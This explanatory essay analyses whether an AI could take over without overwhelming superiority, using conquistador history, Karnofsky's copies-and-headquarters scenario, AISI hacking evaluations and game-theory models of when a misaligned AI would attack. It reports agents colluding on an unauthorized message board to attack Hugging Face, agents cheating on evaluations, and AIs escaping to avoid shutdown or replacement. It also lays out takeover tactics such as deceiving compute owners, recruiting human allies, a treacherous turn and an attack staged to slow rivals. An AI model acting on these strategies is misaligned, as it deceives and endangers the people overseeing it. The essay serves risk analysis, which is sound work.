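Cortés invaded against orders and entered Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, as a guest. He then took the emperor hostage and ruled through him. When a larger Spanish force landed to arrest him, he defeated it and recruited the survivors. The people of the capital drove him out in 1520 with heavy losses, but he came back the next year with a huge army of local allies. Pizarro came to the Inca emperor Atahualpa with promises of peace, ambushed him and gave orders through him for months before killing him. A later puppet emperor, Manco Inca, escaped and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but couldn't retake the Inca capital.

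Kokotajlo first worked from Wikipedia and warned that he was no historian. He later read three histories of the period and decided that the essay had held up. His figure of more than 200,000 people for Tenochtitlan is close to the scholarly estimates of 150,000 to 200,000 that Gardiner reports in *The Aztec Empire*. But he oversimplifies Afonso's campaign. He writes that the Portuguese had completed their plan by 1513, but Afonso failed to take Aden that year and only secured Hormuz in 1515.

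Kokotajlo was impressed by how much these men lacked. They had a tiny fraction of their opponents' resources and knew little about the places they were invading. They also fought each other, and Pizarro's side had a civil war during its conquest. Their technology was better, but Kokotajlo doesn't think it was enough by itself. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had trained them, given them all his equipment and gone home, even though they knew the country far better than he did.

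Kokotajlo guesses that the Europeans also had an edge in strategy and diplomacy because they had practised. The Spanish had already conquered the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports and building forts around Africa, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. The thought experiment doesn't quite prove this, because the 500 local warriors would also have had no distant king to represent, and Kokotajlo notes that all three commanders benefited from claiming that a powerful state would soon send more men.

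He concludes that an AI might only have to be as far ahead of its opponents as Cortés was of his. In a comment on the essay, he goes further and suggests that an AI could take over the world if it surpassed our best people by as much as they surpass the average person.

### How big was the edge?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) treats the Spanish advantage over the Aztecs as overwhelming rather than modest, saying that a country with the only superintelligence "might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs."

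A military historian quoted in the discussion of Kokotajlo's essay puts the military technology of Native American armies thousands of years behind that of farming societies in Europe, Asia and Africa. He thinks horses, steel, disciplined formations or disease would each probably have been enough to win on its own, and that guns mattered less. A Roman army, he says, would have had many of the same advantages if it could have crossed the ocean. Most of the advantages he lists are very old, so his view fits with *Myths of military revolution*, in which Jason Sharman, a Cambridge scholar of international relations, argues that Europe's new weapons and tactics don't explain its early conquests.

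In his later talk, Kokotajlo answered that the Spaniards were far from invincible. Their guns took two minutes to reload, so they mostly fought with swords. Many swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good, and they were nearly wiped out several times. Awe doesn't explain much either. The story that the Aztecs took the Spaniards for gods owes a lot to a Spanish chaplain who published it in 1552. He had never been to the Americas, according to the historian Camilla Townsend's *Burying the White Gods* (2003).

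Afonso is the better example of winning with a small technological lead, since his opponents had gunpowder. But the same military historian says that no other ships in the region could beat Portuguese warships. Afonso was overwhelmingly superior in one area, naval combat, and he mostly attacked places that ships could reach. This is closer to Sotala's idea of a crucial capability than to a slight lead in everything.

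So Kokotajlo probably understates the military edge, at least in the Americas, but no plausible edge would have let 500 Spaniards win by themselves. His lowest figure for the Aztec army at the end of the war is 80,000 warriors, or 160 for each Spaniard. Under the square law, each Spaniard would have had to be worth 25,600 Aztecs, far more than horses and steel could account for.

### Allies

The Spaniards relied on local allies to conquer Mexico and Peru. The archaeologist David Carballo follows the historian Matthew Restall in calling the tale of a mere 500 Spaniards a myth, because tens of thousands of Mesoamericans fought, guided and translated for them (Oxford University Press, 2021). The historian Fernando Cervantes, quoted in Mexico News Daily, thinks the Europeans could not have conquered Mexico or Peru on their own. Restall makes a similar point about Peru, where Pizarro's force would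 probably not have survived Manco's siege of Cuzco in 1536 without its Andean allies.

Kokotajlo agrees about the numbers. He puts the allies' share of Cortés's army at 98%. His figures for the final siege, about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors, imply a slightly higher share. The two sides were roughly equal by then.

MacKay's formula for mixed armies shows how much allies are worth. It treats every fighter as having the force's average effectiveness. We can apply it to the earlier example of 1,000 attackers and 100,000 defenders by supposing that some of the defenders change sides before a square-law battle.

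| Defenders who change sides | Effectiveness each original attacker needs |
|---|---|
| None | 10,000 times a defender's |
| 10% | About 730 times |
| 30% | About 130 times |
| 49% | About 3 times |

If half of the defenders change sides, the attackers need no advantage. The Spaniards' weapons fell far short of the advantage in the top row, but a force that starts out strong enough to be worth joining can win over defenders, and the advantage it needs shrinks as more of them change sides.

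Kokotajlo thinks takeover usually works this way. He describes it as a diplomatic process in which a newcomer gets people to obey by looking like a better bet than the other claimants. Each victory brings more allies for the next battle, and some rivals join without a fight. Kokotajlo can therefore accept the objection that Cortés depended on allies, since it only counts against the legend of the 500. That dependence also means that the superiority claim is wrong about where the power comes from. The winning side did end up about as strong as its opponents, but it got nearly all of that strength from the people it was conquering.

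An AI might also be able to recruit human allies, though the Aztecs were unusually easy to desert. According to Gardiner, they left local rulers in place and kept them obedient mainly through fear, so the empire collapsed once Spanish weapons and disease made it look beatable. Tlaxcala, Cortés's most important ally, had been fighting the Aztecs for decades. The modern world has plenty of rivalries too, and Kokotajlo imagines a war in which people with AI advisers defeat people without them, and the advisers end up in charge. The people on the winning side wouldn't need to know that they were helping an AI conquer anyone.

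Two points count against the AI. Conquering territory doesn't keep making further conquest easier forever, or some empire would presumably have ruled the whole world by now. Distance and slow communication would hinder an AI less than they hindered the Romans, though. Also, the Aztecs couldn't attack Spain, but an AI's enemies would probably control the land where its computers are.

### Smallpox

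Matthew Barnett, another commenter on the essay, thinks it is wrong about the main cause of the conquests. Smallpox reached the Inca Empire before Pizarro did. In about 1526 it killed the emperor and then his heir, which led to the civil war that Pizarro found when he arrived. In Mexico it wrecked the Aztec chain of command. Barnett also points out that Europeans couldn't conquer most of Africa until the late nineteenth century, and people there already had immunity to Old World diseases. If he is right, the conquests are better evidence of the harm done by pandemics, which an AI might cause deliberately, than of what small armies can do.

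Kokotajlo argues that disease alone does not explain these conquests. Afonso had no epidemic to help him. Smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had captured their emperor and allied with Tlaxcala, and it killed his allies as well as his enemies. Even if disease cut the empires' strength by 90%, a small force would still have beaten an opponent 1,000 times its size instead of 10,000 times. Kokotajlo initially added that such conquests might need a time of chaos, though he argued that such times are common. He withdrew this caveat after reading the histories.

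Kokotajlo and Barnett disagree about how much power a society loses when most of its people die. Kokotajlo assumes that 90% fewer people means roughly 90% less power. Barnett thinks that such a society can barely organize itself, so it loses nearly all its power. Lanchester's square law supports Barnett, since it implies that an army reduced to a tenth of its numbers has a hundredth of its strength. But if disease kills the local warriors on both sides at the same rate, the balance between them doesn't change much, and the Spaniards, who had more immunity, become a larger share of their own army.

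Kokotajlo's three examples can't settle how much stronger a side must be to win a war, because none shows a small force conquering a whole empire that was free of epidemics. Cortés and Pizarro conquered empires during epidemics, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who had no epidemic to help him, conquered ports.

### The expeditions that failed

Anyone who looks for astonishing conquests will find some, but Kokotajlo denies that he cherry-picked his cases. He argues that three such men from one part of Europe within a few decades can't all have been lucky geniuses. He also predicted that a third case would exist before he found Afonso by searching online. That is a weak test because he was searching for successes. Counting every expedition of the period would have been a better test.

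When asked in his talk about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo said that perhaps six to twelve parties wandered around the Americas, found little, and starved or otherwise died. He also said there were no other great empires there to attack. In Yucatan, though, Spaniards looked for a local rivalry to exploit, had to settle for unreliable alliances, and never controlled the whole peninsula. As StrategyPage's *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion* summarizes Sharman's book, Europeans built notable land empires only in the Americas between about 1500 and 1800. In Africa and Asia, local armies and disease mostly confined them to small coastal footholds.

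One clear exception refutes the claim that a side always needs overwhelming superiority to win, however many expeditions failed. The failures do matter if the claim is about odds. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, for example, estimated a 40% chance that misaligned AI would take over the world if it had already escaped, sought power and done a trillion dollars of damage. Kokotajlo finds that surprisingly low. His three cases are a reason to raise the estimate a little, but we can't tell by how much without counting the failures.

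### Ruling people and killing them

The Spanish wanted living subjects, so their conquests are much better evidence about loss of control than about extinction. In the first years after conquest, they left most local nobles in place and took over existing systems of tribute and forced labour, which is one reason so few of them could rule so many people. An AI that wanted to rule could sincerely offer its helpers wealth and status. The Spanish gave Tlaxcala favoured treatment, although Kokotajlo also notes that they broke treaties with their allies.

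An AI that openly wanted everyone dead would find few allies, and its enemies would have no reason to surrender. It would have to fight until the other side had nobody left, as armies do in Lanchester's equations but rarely in real wars. The fight would also get harder as people scattered. In MacKay's model of blind fire, an army that spreads out over ten times the area makes each enemy gun a tenth as effective.

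The AI could hide its aim. It could gain power with human help, as Cortés did, and turn on its helpers once it no longer needed them. Conquest would then be a step towards extinction, and might require only the kind of advantage that Kokotajlo describes. But the conquistadors never stopped needing their subjects, so we can learn little from their history about how an AI would get from conquest to extinction.

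A death toll need not depend on the strength of an army. For example, smallpox killed people in the Inca Empire before Pizarro's 168 men arrived.

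## Could AIs no cleverer than people win by numbers and position?

Cortés and Pizarro had to find allies because they could not copy their own soldiers, but an AI is a computer program, and anyone with enough computers can run more copies of it. In a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AIs could defeat humanity this way even if each copy were only as capable as a skilled person. He asks what would happen if such AIs worked together to overthrow us, and leaves their possible motives to other essays.

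### Several hundred million copies

Karnofsky imagines an AI that can do anything a person working remotely on a computer could do. Training such an AI takes far more computing power than running one copy of it, so once training is over, the developer can run many copies on the same computers.

He takes his numbers from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing such an AI would need. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single step of arithmetic. Karnofsky assumes that training takes 10³⁰ FLOP and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run. The computing that went into training would therefore run one copy for

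10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds,

or about 317 million years. It could equally run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than a hundred times the US armed forces, reserves included, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies wouldn't need sleep either. A full-time worker puts in about 2,000 of the year's 8,760 hours, so copies working at human speed would get through as much as 1.4 billion full-time workers.

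The answer changes a lot if either assumption does.

| Computing used for training | Computing needed to run each copy | Copies that could run for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ FLOP (Karnofsky) | 10¹⁴ FLOP per second (Karnofsky) | 317 million |
| 10³⁰ FLOP | 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 32 million |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | 3.2 million |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 320,000 |

Karnofsky chose numbers that fit an AI arriving fairly soon, around 2036. He assumes the AI needs about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate to run, and that its training run is about ten times as large as she expected developers to manage by then. He says her central estimates would produce even more copies, but later.

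A reader asked Karnofsky what would happen if the developer had spent its whole budget on training. He replied that once the AI had proved valuable, someone would probably provide the same amount again to run it.

### What has changed since 2022

AI has improved quickly, at least at some kinds of work. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures the length of hacking tasks they can complete by how long a human expert would need. In February 2026 it estimated that the length of task a model could complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published that May, reports that two newer models had exceeded this trend. It also calculates a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks, using data from METR, a research non-profit.

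Hacking and software are a small part of human work, but these trends make 2036 seem less early for human-level AI than it did in 2022. An earlier arrival would weaken Karnofsky's calculation, because the developer would probably have less computing power to train the AI with, and so fewer computers to run copies on. The lower rows of the table would then be more realistic than the top one.

The cost of running a copy also depends on how much text it generates. AISI let models generate up to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in its simulated attacks, and the best ones were still improving when they reached the limit. A developer may therefore have to choose between many copies and fewer, better ones. Karnofsky allows for this, and expects the total output to be at least as high either way.

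For a billion dollars, a company could run roughly 10,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra for a year at current prices. In a hacking test that AISI published in December 2026, the model typically worked for 15.4 hours at a cost of $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). That is about $11 an hour, or $96,000 for a year without a break. Running Karnofsky's 317 million copies for a year would cost about $30 trillion, roughly a quarter of what the world produces in that time.

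Prices will probably fall, and a developer presumably pays less than its customers do. But an AI built in the next few years seems likely to start out closer in size to a very large company than to humanity, and it would have to grow from there.

### Money, allies and a headquarters

Karnofsky expects the copies to grow in number by working. They could earn money as programmers, scientists or financial traders and use it to rent more computers. They could also find ways to run more copies on the same computers, and the new copies could do the same. Eventually there might be billions of them, with an economy at least as big as the human one.

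Until then, the AIs would be vulnerable, because people who realized what was happening could attack or switch off the few places where most of the computers were. Karnofsky therefore thinks the AIs would need at least one "AI headquarters", meaning property they control and can safely use for computers, research and factories.

He suggests several ways to get one. Human allies could rent or buy one in their own names. Some might do so because the AIs had deceived or threatened them, others because the AIs had promised, perhaps sincerely, to treat them well after taking over. The AIs could also stay where they were and trick the company that owned the computers into thinking the AIs were still doing its work. If armies had already put AIs in charge of drones and other equipment, the AIs might be able to defend some territory, or a government might agree to protect them.

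The headquarters would then expand until it could deter an attack, as many small countries can today. People might know that the AIs there were gathering resources and breaking laws, but not how serious the threat was. When the AIs were strong enough, they would attack with the help of AIs elsewhere, including ones that people were relying on for defence.

Keeping human-level AIs scarce might not prevent this. Karnofsky quotes the researcher Carl Shulman's description of such a world as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks." Most of the world's computers would not be running human-level AIs, so one escaped AI that took over enough of them could copy itself many times with little competition.

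The headquarters is the hardest part of this story to believe. There is some evidence for the earlier steps. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports AISI's finding that models are quickly getting better at the skills needed to copy themselves. But copying a program to another computer is much easier than holding a building that a government wants to enter. People could also cut off the building's electricity, unless the AIs generated their own.

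Even if Karnofsky's whole story is plausible, it doesn't refute the milder version of the superiority claim, that an AI needs more power than everyone else combined. His AIs attack once they have enough machines and weapons to defeat the rest of humanity combined. When he discusses whether rival companies and governments would keep each other's AIs in check, he says what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans. His argument shows that the AIs might not have to be cleverer than people, but they still end up stronger.

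### Borrowed power

An AI might need much less of an advantage if people had already put it in an important position. Sotala points out that developers might choose to release an AI, although most stories about AI takeover begin with developers trying to confine it. They might be under pressure from competitors, feel sure that the AI is safe, or think it deserves freedom. Criminals or terrorists might also release one for their own purposes, as might people who are close to death and have little to lose.

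An AI could gain control while officially remaining confined. Sotala imagines one that only gives a company advice. Its advice has always been right, so no manager wants to risk their job by ignoring it. In one of his scenarios, the company is Google, and the AI nudges it into increasingly questionable actions and secretly sabotages other people's AI projects. Google, under the AI's control, eventually becomes the dominant power in the world.

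An AI advising Google wouldn't need hundreds of millions of copies or a headquarters, since Google already has the computers, money and lawyers. But the AI would have to give good advice for years, and Google would have to outgrow every government's ability to restrain it, which would be hard to do. An AI advising a government that already had a large army would start closer to that point.

### Crucial capabilities

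Sotala's idea of a crucial capability starts from why people worry about superintelligence. They assume it would have the abilities needed to take over the world. An AI with only those abilities would be just as worrying, even if it were bad at poetry or at running a company.

He concentrates on social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, which could each do major damage, but he doesn't claim the list is complete. He suggests asking how good an AI would have to be at each one to be dangerous, where "dangerous" can mean anything from a bad month to the end of humanity.

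The answer depends on the world's defences as well as the AI's abilities. Sotala notes that the better the world's biological defences are, the more skill in biological warfare an AI would need to pose a major risk. The same is true of hacking. Suppose attacks disable 100 essential services a day. If each takes five days to restore, about 500 will be down at any time. If engineers learn to restore them in one day, only about 100 will be down, even though the attacker is as skilled as before.

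This makes it impossible to name one level of ability at which AI becomes dangerous. It also means that an AI can become more dangerous without improving, if people connect more of their lives to badly defended computers or let their defences decay.

### Breaking into computer networks

AISI tests AI models on simulated company networks. An attack on one of these, "The Last Ones", takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to taking over the whole network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete the attack. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The next best model averaged 16.

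Models have since solved two other simulations. "Cooling Tower" involves industrial equipment, and "Zero Energy" involves a better-protected company that does sensitive research.

| Published | Model | Simulation | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
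| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | None |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | All 11 completed |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | All 12 |

The December result is the most striking. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and, unlike in its earlier simulations, didn't plant a way in. It gave the models only a goal, and they designed experiments and built their own tools. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would succeed.

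The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, a mistake in the setup gave the models a head start, and nobody was defending the network. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes AISI as saying that a real attacker would also have to get into the network first, then avoid or outrun the security team.

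Models may be worse at hiding than at breaking in. In September 2026, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gave the model a perfect average score for simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Its score for evasion was 52%, compared with Sol's 51%. Being noticed might not matter to an AI trying to damage one company, but it would matter a great deal to one that had to stay hidden while it built a headquarters.

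Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves. It also says the models' test results don't show that they could evade a capable security team, Help Net Security reports.

A state is much harder to bring down than a company. In late November 2026, an AI-assisted attack knocked out several online systems at the UK's benefits department. Millions of people could not manage their benefits for days, according to Qubit's *Öt óra kellett az OpenAI modelljének* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The government had not named the attacker, and the term "AI-assisted" doesn't specify how much of the work people did. Some claimants must have suffered, but the attack didn't threaten the country's army, its power supply or the government's hold on office. To make civilization collapse,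 attackers would have to disrupt most essential services in most countries in a similar way, and keep doing so faster than people could repair them.

### Persuading people

An AI good enough at social manipulation could get people to do what it couldn't do itself. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint by Hackenburg and colleagues at AISI and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

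These results count against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not be much better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They don't refute it, because someone who donates money may be glad they did. Persuading an officer to hand over a weapon would be much harder than persuading someone to donate, because the officer would have training and colleagues to consult, and would face prison for agreeing.

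Numbers would help the AI here, though. A human canvasser can talk to one household at a time, while copies of an AI could talk to millions. If one person in 100,000 would agree to help an AI with something seriously wrong, an AI that approached ten million people would find about 100 helpers. At least one of the others would probably report it, so an AI that needed secrecy couldn't recruit this openly. But an AI that wanted to win an election or start a riot might not need secrecy, and could ask people to do things that are legal.

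### The attack on Hugging Face

Karnofsky's argument requires the copies to work together. An incident in July 2026 showed that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) sometimes do this without being told to. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) reported that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

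METR thought the agents' main motive was to find out how the test was scored, and they don't seem to have been seeking power. They ran on OpenAI's computers and had no base elsewhere. They broke into one company, which is far less serious than threatening a state.

The attack took place from July 11 to 13, but according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company didn't discover that its own agents were probably responsible until July 20. A week might be plenty of time for an AI to copy itself elsewhere, though not to build factories. OpenAI also says that Astra, its most capable model at the time, had no part in the attack.

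Other AIs have attacked outsiders without permission. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine hacking tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Such incidents make it harder to argue that AIs would never attack anyone unless a person told them to, but they are much weaker evidence about whether AIs could win.

### What could hold the copies back?

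A population of AI copies is less formidable than a human population of the same size, because the copies have the same weaknesses. Suppose one AI has a 1% chance of solving some problem. If 100 AIs had independent chances, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). But if the 1% is the chance that this kind of AI has the necessary ability, the chance is still 1% with 100 copies.

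The Zero Energy results look more like the second case. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and the two Astra models succeeded every time they finished, so running a thousand more copies of Sol might have achieved very little. Using many copies of one AI could also help defenders, since whatever detects or stops one copy may work on all of them. But defenders have a similar weakness, because thousands of organizations use the same software, and an AI that found a way into one might have found a way into them all.

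The copies might also refuse to cooperate. Karnofsky's conclusion depends on his assumption that they will cooperate. When a reader asked about this, he said there was no clear answer, but that AIs developed in very similar ways might well share many goals. The Hugging Face attack partly supports him, but those agents came from one company and were all taking the same test, and about 500 of them did not join in. AIs from rival companies might have different goals, and could even have reason to attack before a competitor did.

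Different people would also control different copies, as Grace points out. The population as a whole would threaten humanity only if most copies turned against their owners at about the same time. A smaller number might be enough if they were running critical systems.

People would also have AIs on their side. In August 2026, OpenAI offered approved defenders a less restricted model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. In testing, it responded to 95% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol responded to 1.5%, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). AISI used several models for two weeks to look for weaknesses in a test version of its research system. The models found a previously unknown fault that would have let an intruder impersonate other users, and AISI fixed it.

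Defenders also get a short head start. AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. The Decoder reports that the gap was about seven months on AISI's simulated networks. A bank or hospital that takes a year to replace an old system will fall behind. The National Cyber Security Centre now tells organizations to fix weaknesses within hours.

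All this assumes that the defenders' AIs do what the defenders want. AISI found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability, and a model that cheats on a test might also cheat when asked to check a network for intruders. The defenders would be a little worse off than they think if the model merely skipped some of the work, but if it were secretly helping the attackers, they would have given the attackers access to everything they were trying to protect.

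## Would an AI attack before it was sure of winning?

A misaligned AI has a good reason to behave well while it is weak. If it attacks too soon and loses, people will probably delete or retrain it, and it will never achieve its goals. If it cooperates until nobody can stop it, it only delays achieving them. Bostrom calls the moment when such an AI stops cooperating the "treacherous turn". Years of good behaviour would therefore be little evidence of how an AI would act once it was strong, because a misaligned AI would have behaved just as well.

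Sotala notes that people usually expect an AI to turn on humanity when it can achieve a decisive strategic advantage. An AI that will one day be able to take over the world seems to have no reason to act earlier. If so, the claim that an AI needs overwhelming superiority could be false in theory but still hold in practice, because a weaker AI that could do terrible harm would wait until it was overwhelmingly strong. This argument assumes that the AI can wait without losing its chance.

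### Rivals and replacements

The blogger titotal has a simple model in which waiting is dangerous for an AI. It borrows some common assumptions from arguments for alarm, though titotal doesn't necessarily accept them. Each AI wants the whole world for a single purpose, so an AI that wants to fill the world with paperclips is a mortal enemy of one that wants to fill it with pencils, and both are enemies of humanity. To get its way, an AI has to defeat humanity and then the other AIs.

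Let *P* be the chance that the AI would defeat humanity if it attacked now. Let *N* be the number of AIs, including this one, and suppose that each is equally likely to win a war among them. The AI's chance of both defeating humanity and winning that war is *P*/*N*. Waiting raises *P*, because the AI gathers knowledge and resources, but it also raises *N*, because people keep building AIs.

As an illustration, suppose *P* starts at 1% and doubles every year, while *N* starts at one and grows by half every year.

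| Years of waiting | Chance of defeating humanity | Number of AIs | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 4% | 2.3 | 1.8% |
| 4 | 16% | 5.1 | 3.2% |
| 6 | 64% | 11.4 | 5.6% |
| 6.6 | 100% | 14.8 | 6.8% |
| 8 | 100% | 25.6 | 3.9% |
| 10 | 100% | 57.7 | 1.7% |

This AI should attack after about 6.6 years, as soon as it is certain to defeat humanity. After that, waiting only brings more rivals.

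With the growth rates swapped, *P* grows by half each year and *N* doubles, so the overall chance starts at 1% and falls by a quarter every year. By the time the AI is sure of defeating humanity, more than 11 years later, there are over 2,600 AIs and its overall chance is about 0.04%. It would do best to attack on the first day, when it is 99% likely to lose. Starting at 10% or 0.001% wouldn't change this, because only the growth rates matter. titotal concludes that the AIs that improve most slowly are the most likely to attack at once.

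Even an AI that is improving quickly might not wait until it is certain of winning. Suppose the AI in the first example has a second plan, whose chance of success triples every year but never exceeds 50%. It reaches 50% after about 3.6 years, when there are only about four AIs, so the overall chance is about 12%. The AI would rather attack humanity then, with a 50% chance of success, than wait three more years to be sure of winning.

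The rival could also be the AI's own successor. Developers keep replacing their AIs with newer versions, which may have different goals. An AI that has a 1% chance of winning today and would have a 2% chance next year should attack today if it thinks its developer is more than 50% likely to replace it before then.

An AI might move early for a smaller goal than taking over the world. Sotala points out that it might turn on its developers just to gain more freedom, or to protect itself from stronger AIs. In the AI Futures Project's fictional scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), an AI expects its developer to shut it down. Long before it is strong enough to take over, it escapes by letting foreign hackers steal a copy of it, and then allies with a rival AI.

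An AI could also gain time by slowing its rivals down. titotal suggests that the most obvious way is to make people more worried about AI safety, perhaps by getting another AI to carry out an attack that kills hundreds or thousands of people. Suppose an AI in the second example does this after three years. The plan halves its chance of defeating humanity, but from then on the number of AIs grows by only 20% a year. Its overall chance still eventually reaches about 2%, twice what it would get by attacking on the first day. If the plan takes six years instead, there are too many rivals by then, and the AI should attack at once.

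Each AI may be less isolated than in the model, because several AIs could pool their knowledge and attack together. titotal doubts that such an alliance would last, because each member plans to destroy the others and might gain by striking first. In titotal's illustration, two AIs get 50 points each if they both wait, but one that betrays a waiting partner gets 51. That one-point advantage makes betrayal look inevitable. If betrayal gave 49 points instead, two AIs that trusted each other could both wait.

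The paperclip and pencil AIs could also divide the world, or draw lots for it, instead of fighting to the death. The political scientist Robert Powell (2006) argues that disputes over indivisible things are really commitment problems, in which the two sides could find a deal but can't trust each other to keep it.

### Desperate attacks

Sotala describes a similar world in a scenario called "The wars of the desperate AIs". Many groups have built misaligned AIs, none of them enormously capable. Each AI suspects that another is more capable, and that its own poor chances will only get worse. The AIs attack, and some do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

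These attacks could kill millions of people even if none of the AIs came close to outclassing humanity, since a single crucial capability might be enough. Sotala adds that such a catastrophe could leave governments less able to cooperate and plan ahead, making it easier for the next AI to do something worse.

Even if each attack would probably fail, the chance that at least one succeeds can also grow with repeated attempts, though perhaps not very quickly. Later attacks might fail for the same reasons as earlier ones, and people would presumably improve their defences after the first few.

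titotal finds this fairly reassuring. If early AIs can't take over quickly, the world won't look normal while they compete. Old versions of AIs would sabotage new ones, AI projects would mysteriously disappear, and AIs would inform on each other to win people's trust. A slow takeover would come with "a fireworks display of warning shots", at least if people were watching. AIs might even help humanity against whichever of them was closest to winning.

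This optimism depends on titotal's views that taking over the world is very hard and that early AIs will be quite stupid. On those assumptions, rivals would multiply much faster than any AI's chances of winning improved. This is probably a minority view among people concerned with AI safety, as titotal admits. If an AI could become overwhelmingly powerful within months, it might have no serious rivals, and people might not get any warnings.

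A warning also helps only if people recognize it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 seem to have been trying to learn how their test worked, not to gain power. People will disagree about whether the attack was an early sign of AIs turning on humans or a badly run test.

### Why not make a deal?

An AI that would probably lose a war could try to bargain instead. Goldstein starts from the theory of war that Fearon set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Because fighting harms both sides, an explanation of war between rational opponents has to show what stopped them from reaching a deal that both preferred, not just that each had something to gain by fighting.

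Suppose an AI and humanity are in dispute over the world's resources. The AI has a 70% chance of winning them all, and each side would lose the equivalent of 10% of the total in a war. On average, the AI would get 60% from a war (70% − 10%), and humanity would get 20% (30% − 10%). Both sides should therefore prefer any settlement that gives the AI between 60% and 80% of the resources, and humanity the rest, to war.

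A different chance of winning would move this range of settlements up or down but wouldn't eliminate it. Game Theory 101's *The Algebraic Bargaining Model of War* shows that the two sides always have some settlement they both prefer to war, as long as fighting causes losses.

An AI that expects to be deleted may have nothing to lose by fighting, but it might do better by making a deal. If its chance of winning is 1%, it should accept any deal that gives it more than 1% of what it wants. The AI in the AI Futures Project's story considers a deal with humans as well as a takeover. But a weak AI can't be sure people would keep their promises once it had given up its chance to fight. If it expects them to delete it anyway, a 1% chance of winning is better than a deal.

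According to Fearon, rational opponents fail to reach a deal for essentially two reasons. They may have private information about their own strength or determination and a reason to lie about it, or they may be unable to commit to keeping a deal.

Fearon cites evidence from the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 that fits the first reason. Many Russians had a low opinion of the Japanese military, perhaps because the Japanese army deliberately kept its abilities secret. The war also shows that a country may attack without being certain of winning. Japan attacked and won, even though few of its leaders, apart from junior officers, seem to have been very confident of victory. The navy had asked for a two-week delay to improve its odds.

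### When the two sides disagree about the odds

In the example above, both sides knew that the AI had a 70% chance of winning. Suppose humanity instead thinks its own chance is 60%. After subtracting its costs of war, it now expects fighting to leave it with the equivalent of 50% of the resources, so it won't let the AI have more than half. The AI still won't accept less than 60%, so no deal can satisfy both. This happens whenever the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 100% plus the combined costs of war. Here the estimates add up to 130%, which is above the limit of 120%.

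This is the kind of information failure Goldstein expects between AIs and humans. He points out that an AI's abilities are hard to measure and that nobody has ever fought a war against AIs. Biological and chemical weapons might not work on them. Much of the fighting might be for control of computer networks instead of territory, and an AI might make decisions far faster than people could follow.

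These are mostly reasons why the odds would be hard to estimate, and two sides that were both unsure could still agree that the odds were about even. Goldstein recognizes this, and replies that AIs and humans may analyse the same information very differently, that both would have reasons to bluff, and that people would probably be overconfident. The last point seems the strongest. People who can only imagine an AI as an obedient tool might put their own chance of victory at 100%. With the same costs as before, they would give up at most 10% of the resources to avoid a war, and any AI that thought it had more than a 20% chance of winning would rather fight than accept that offer.

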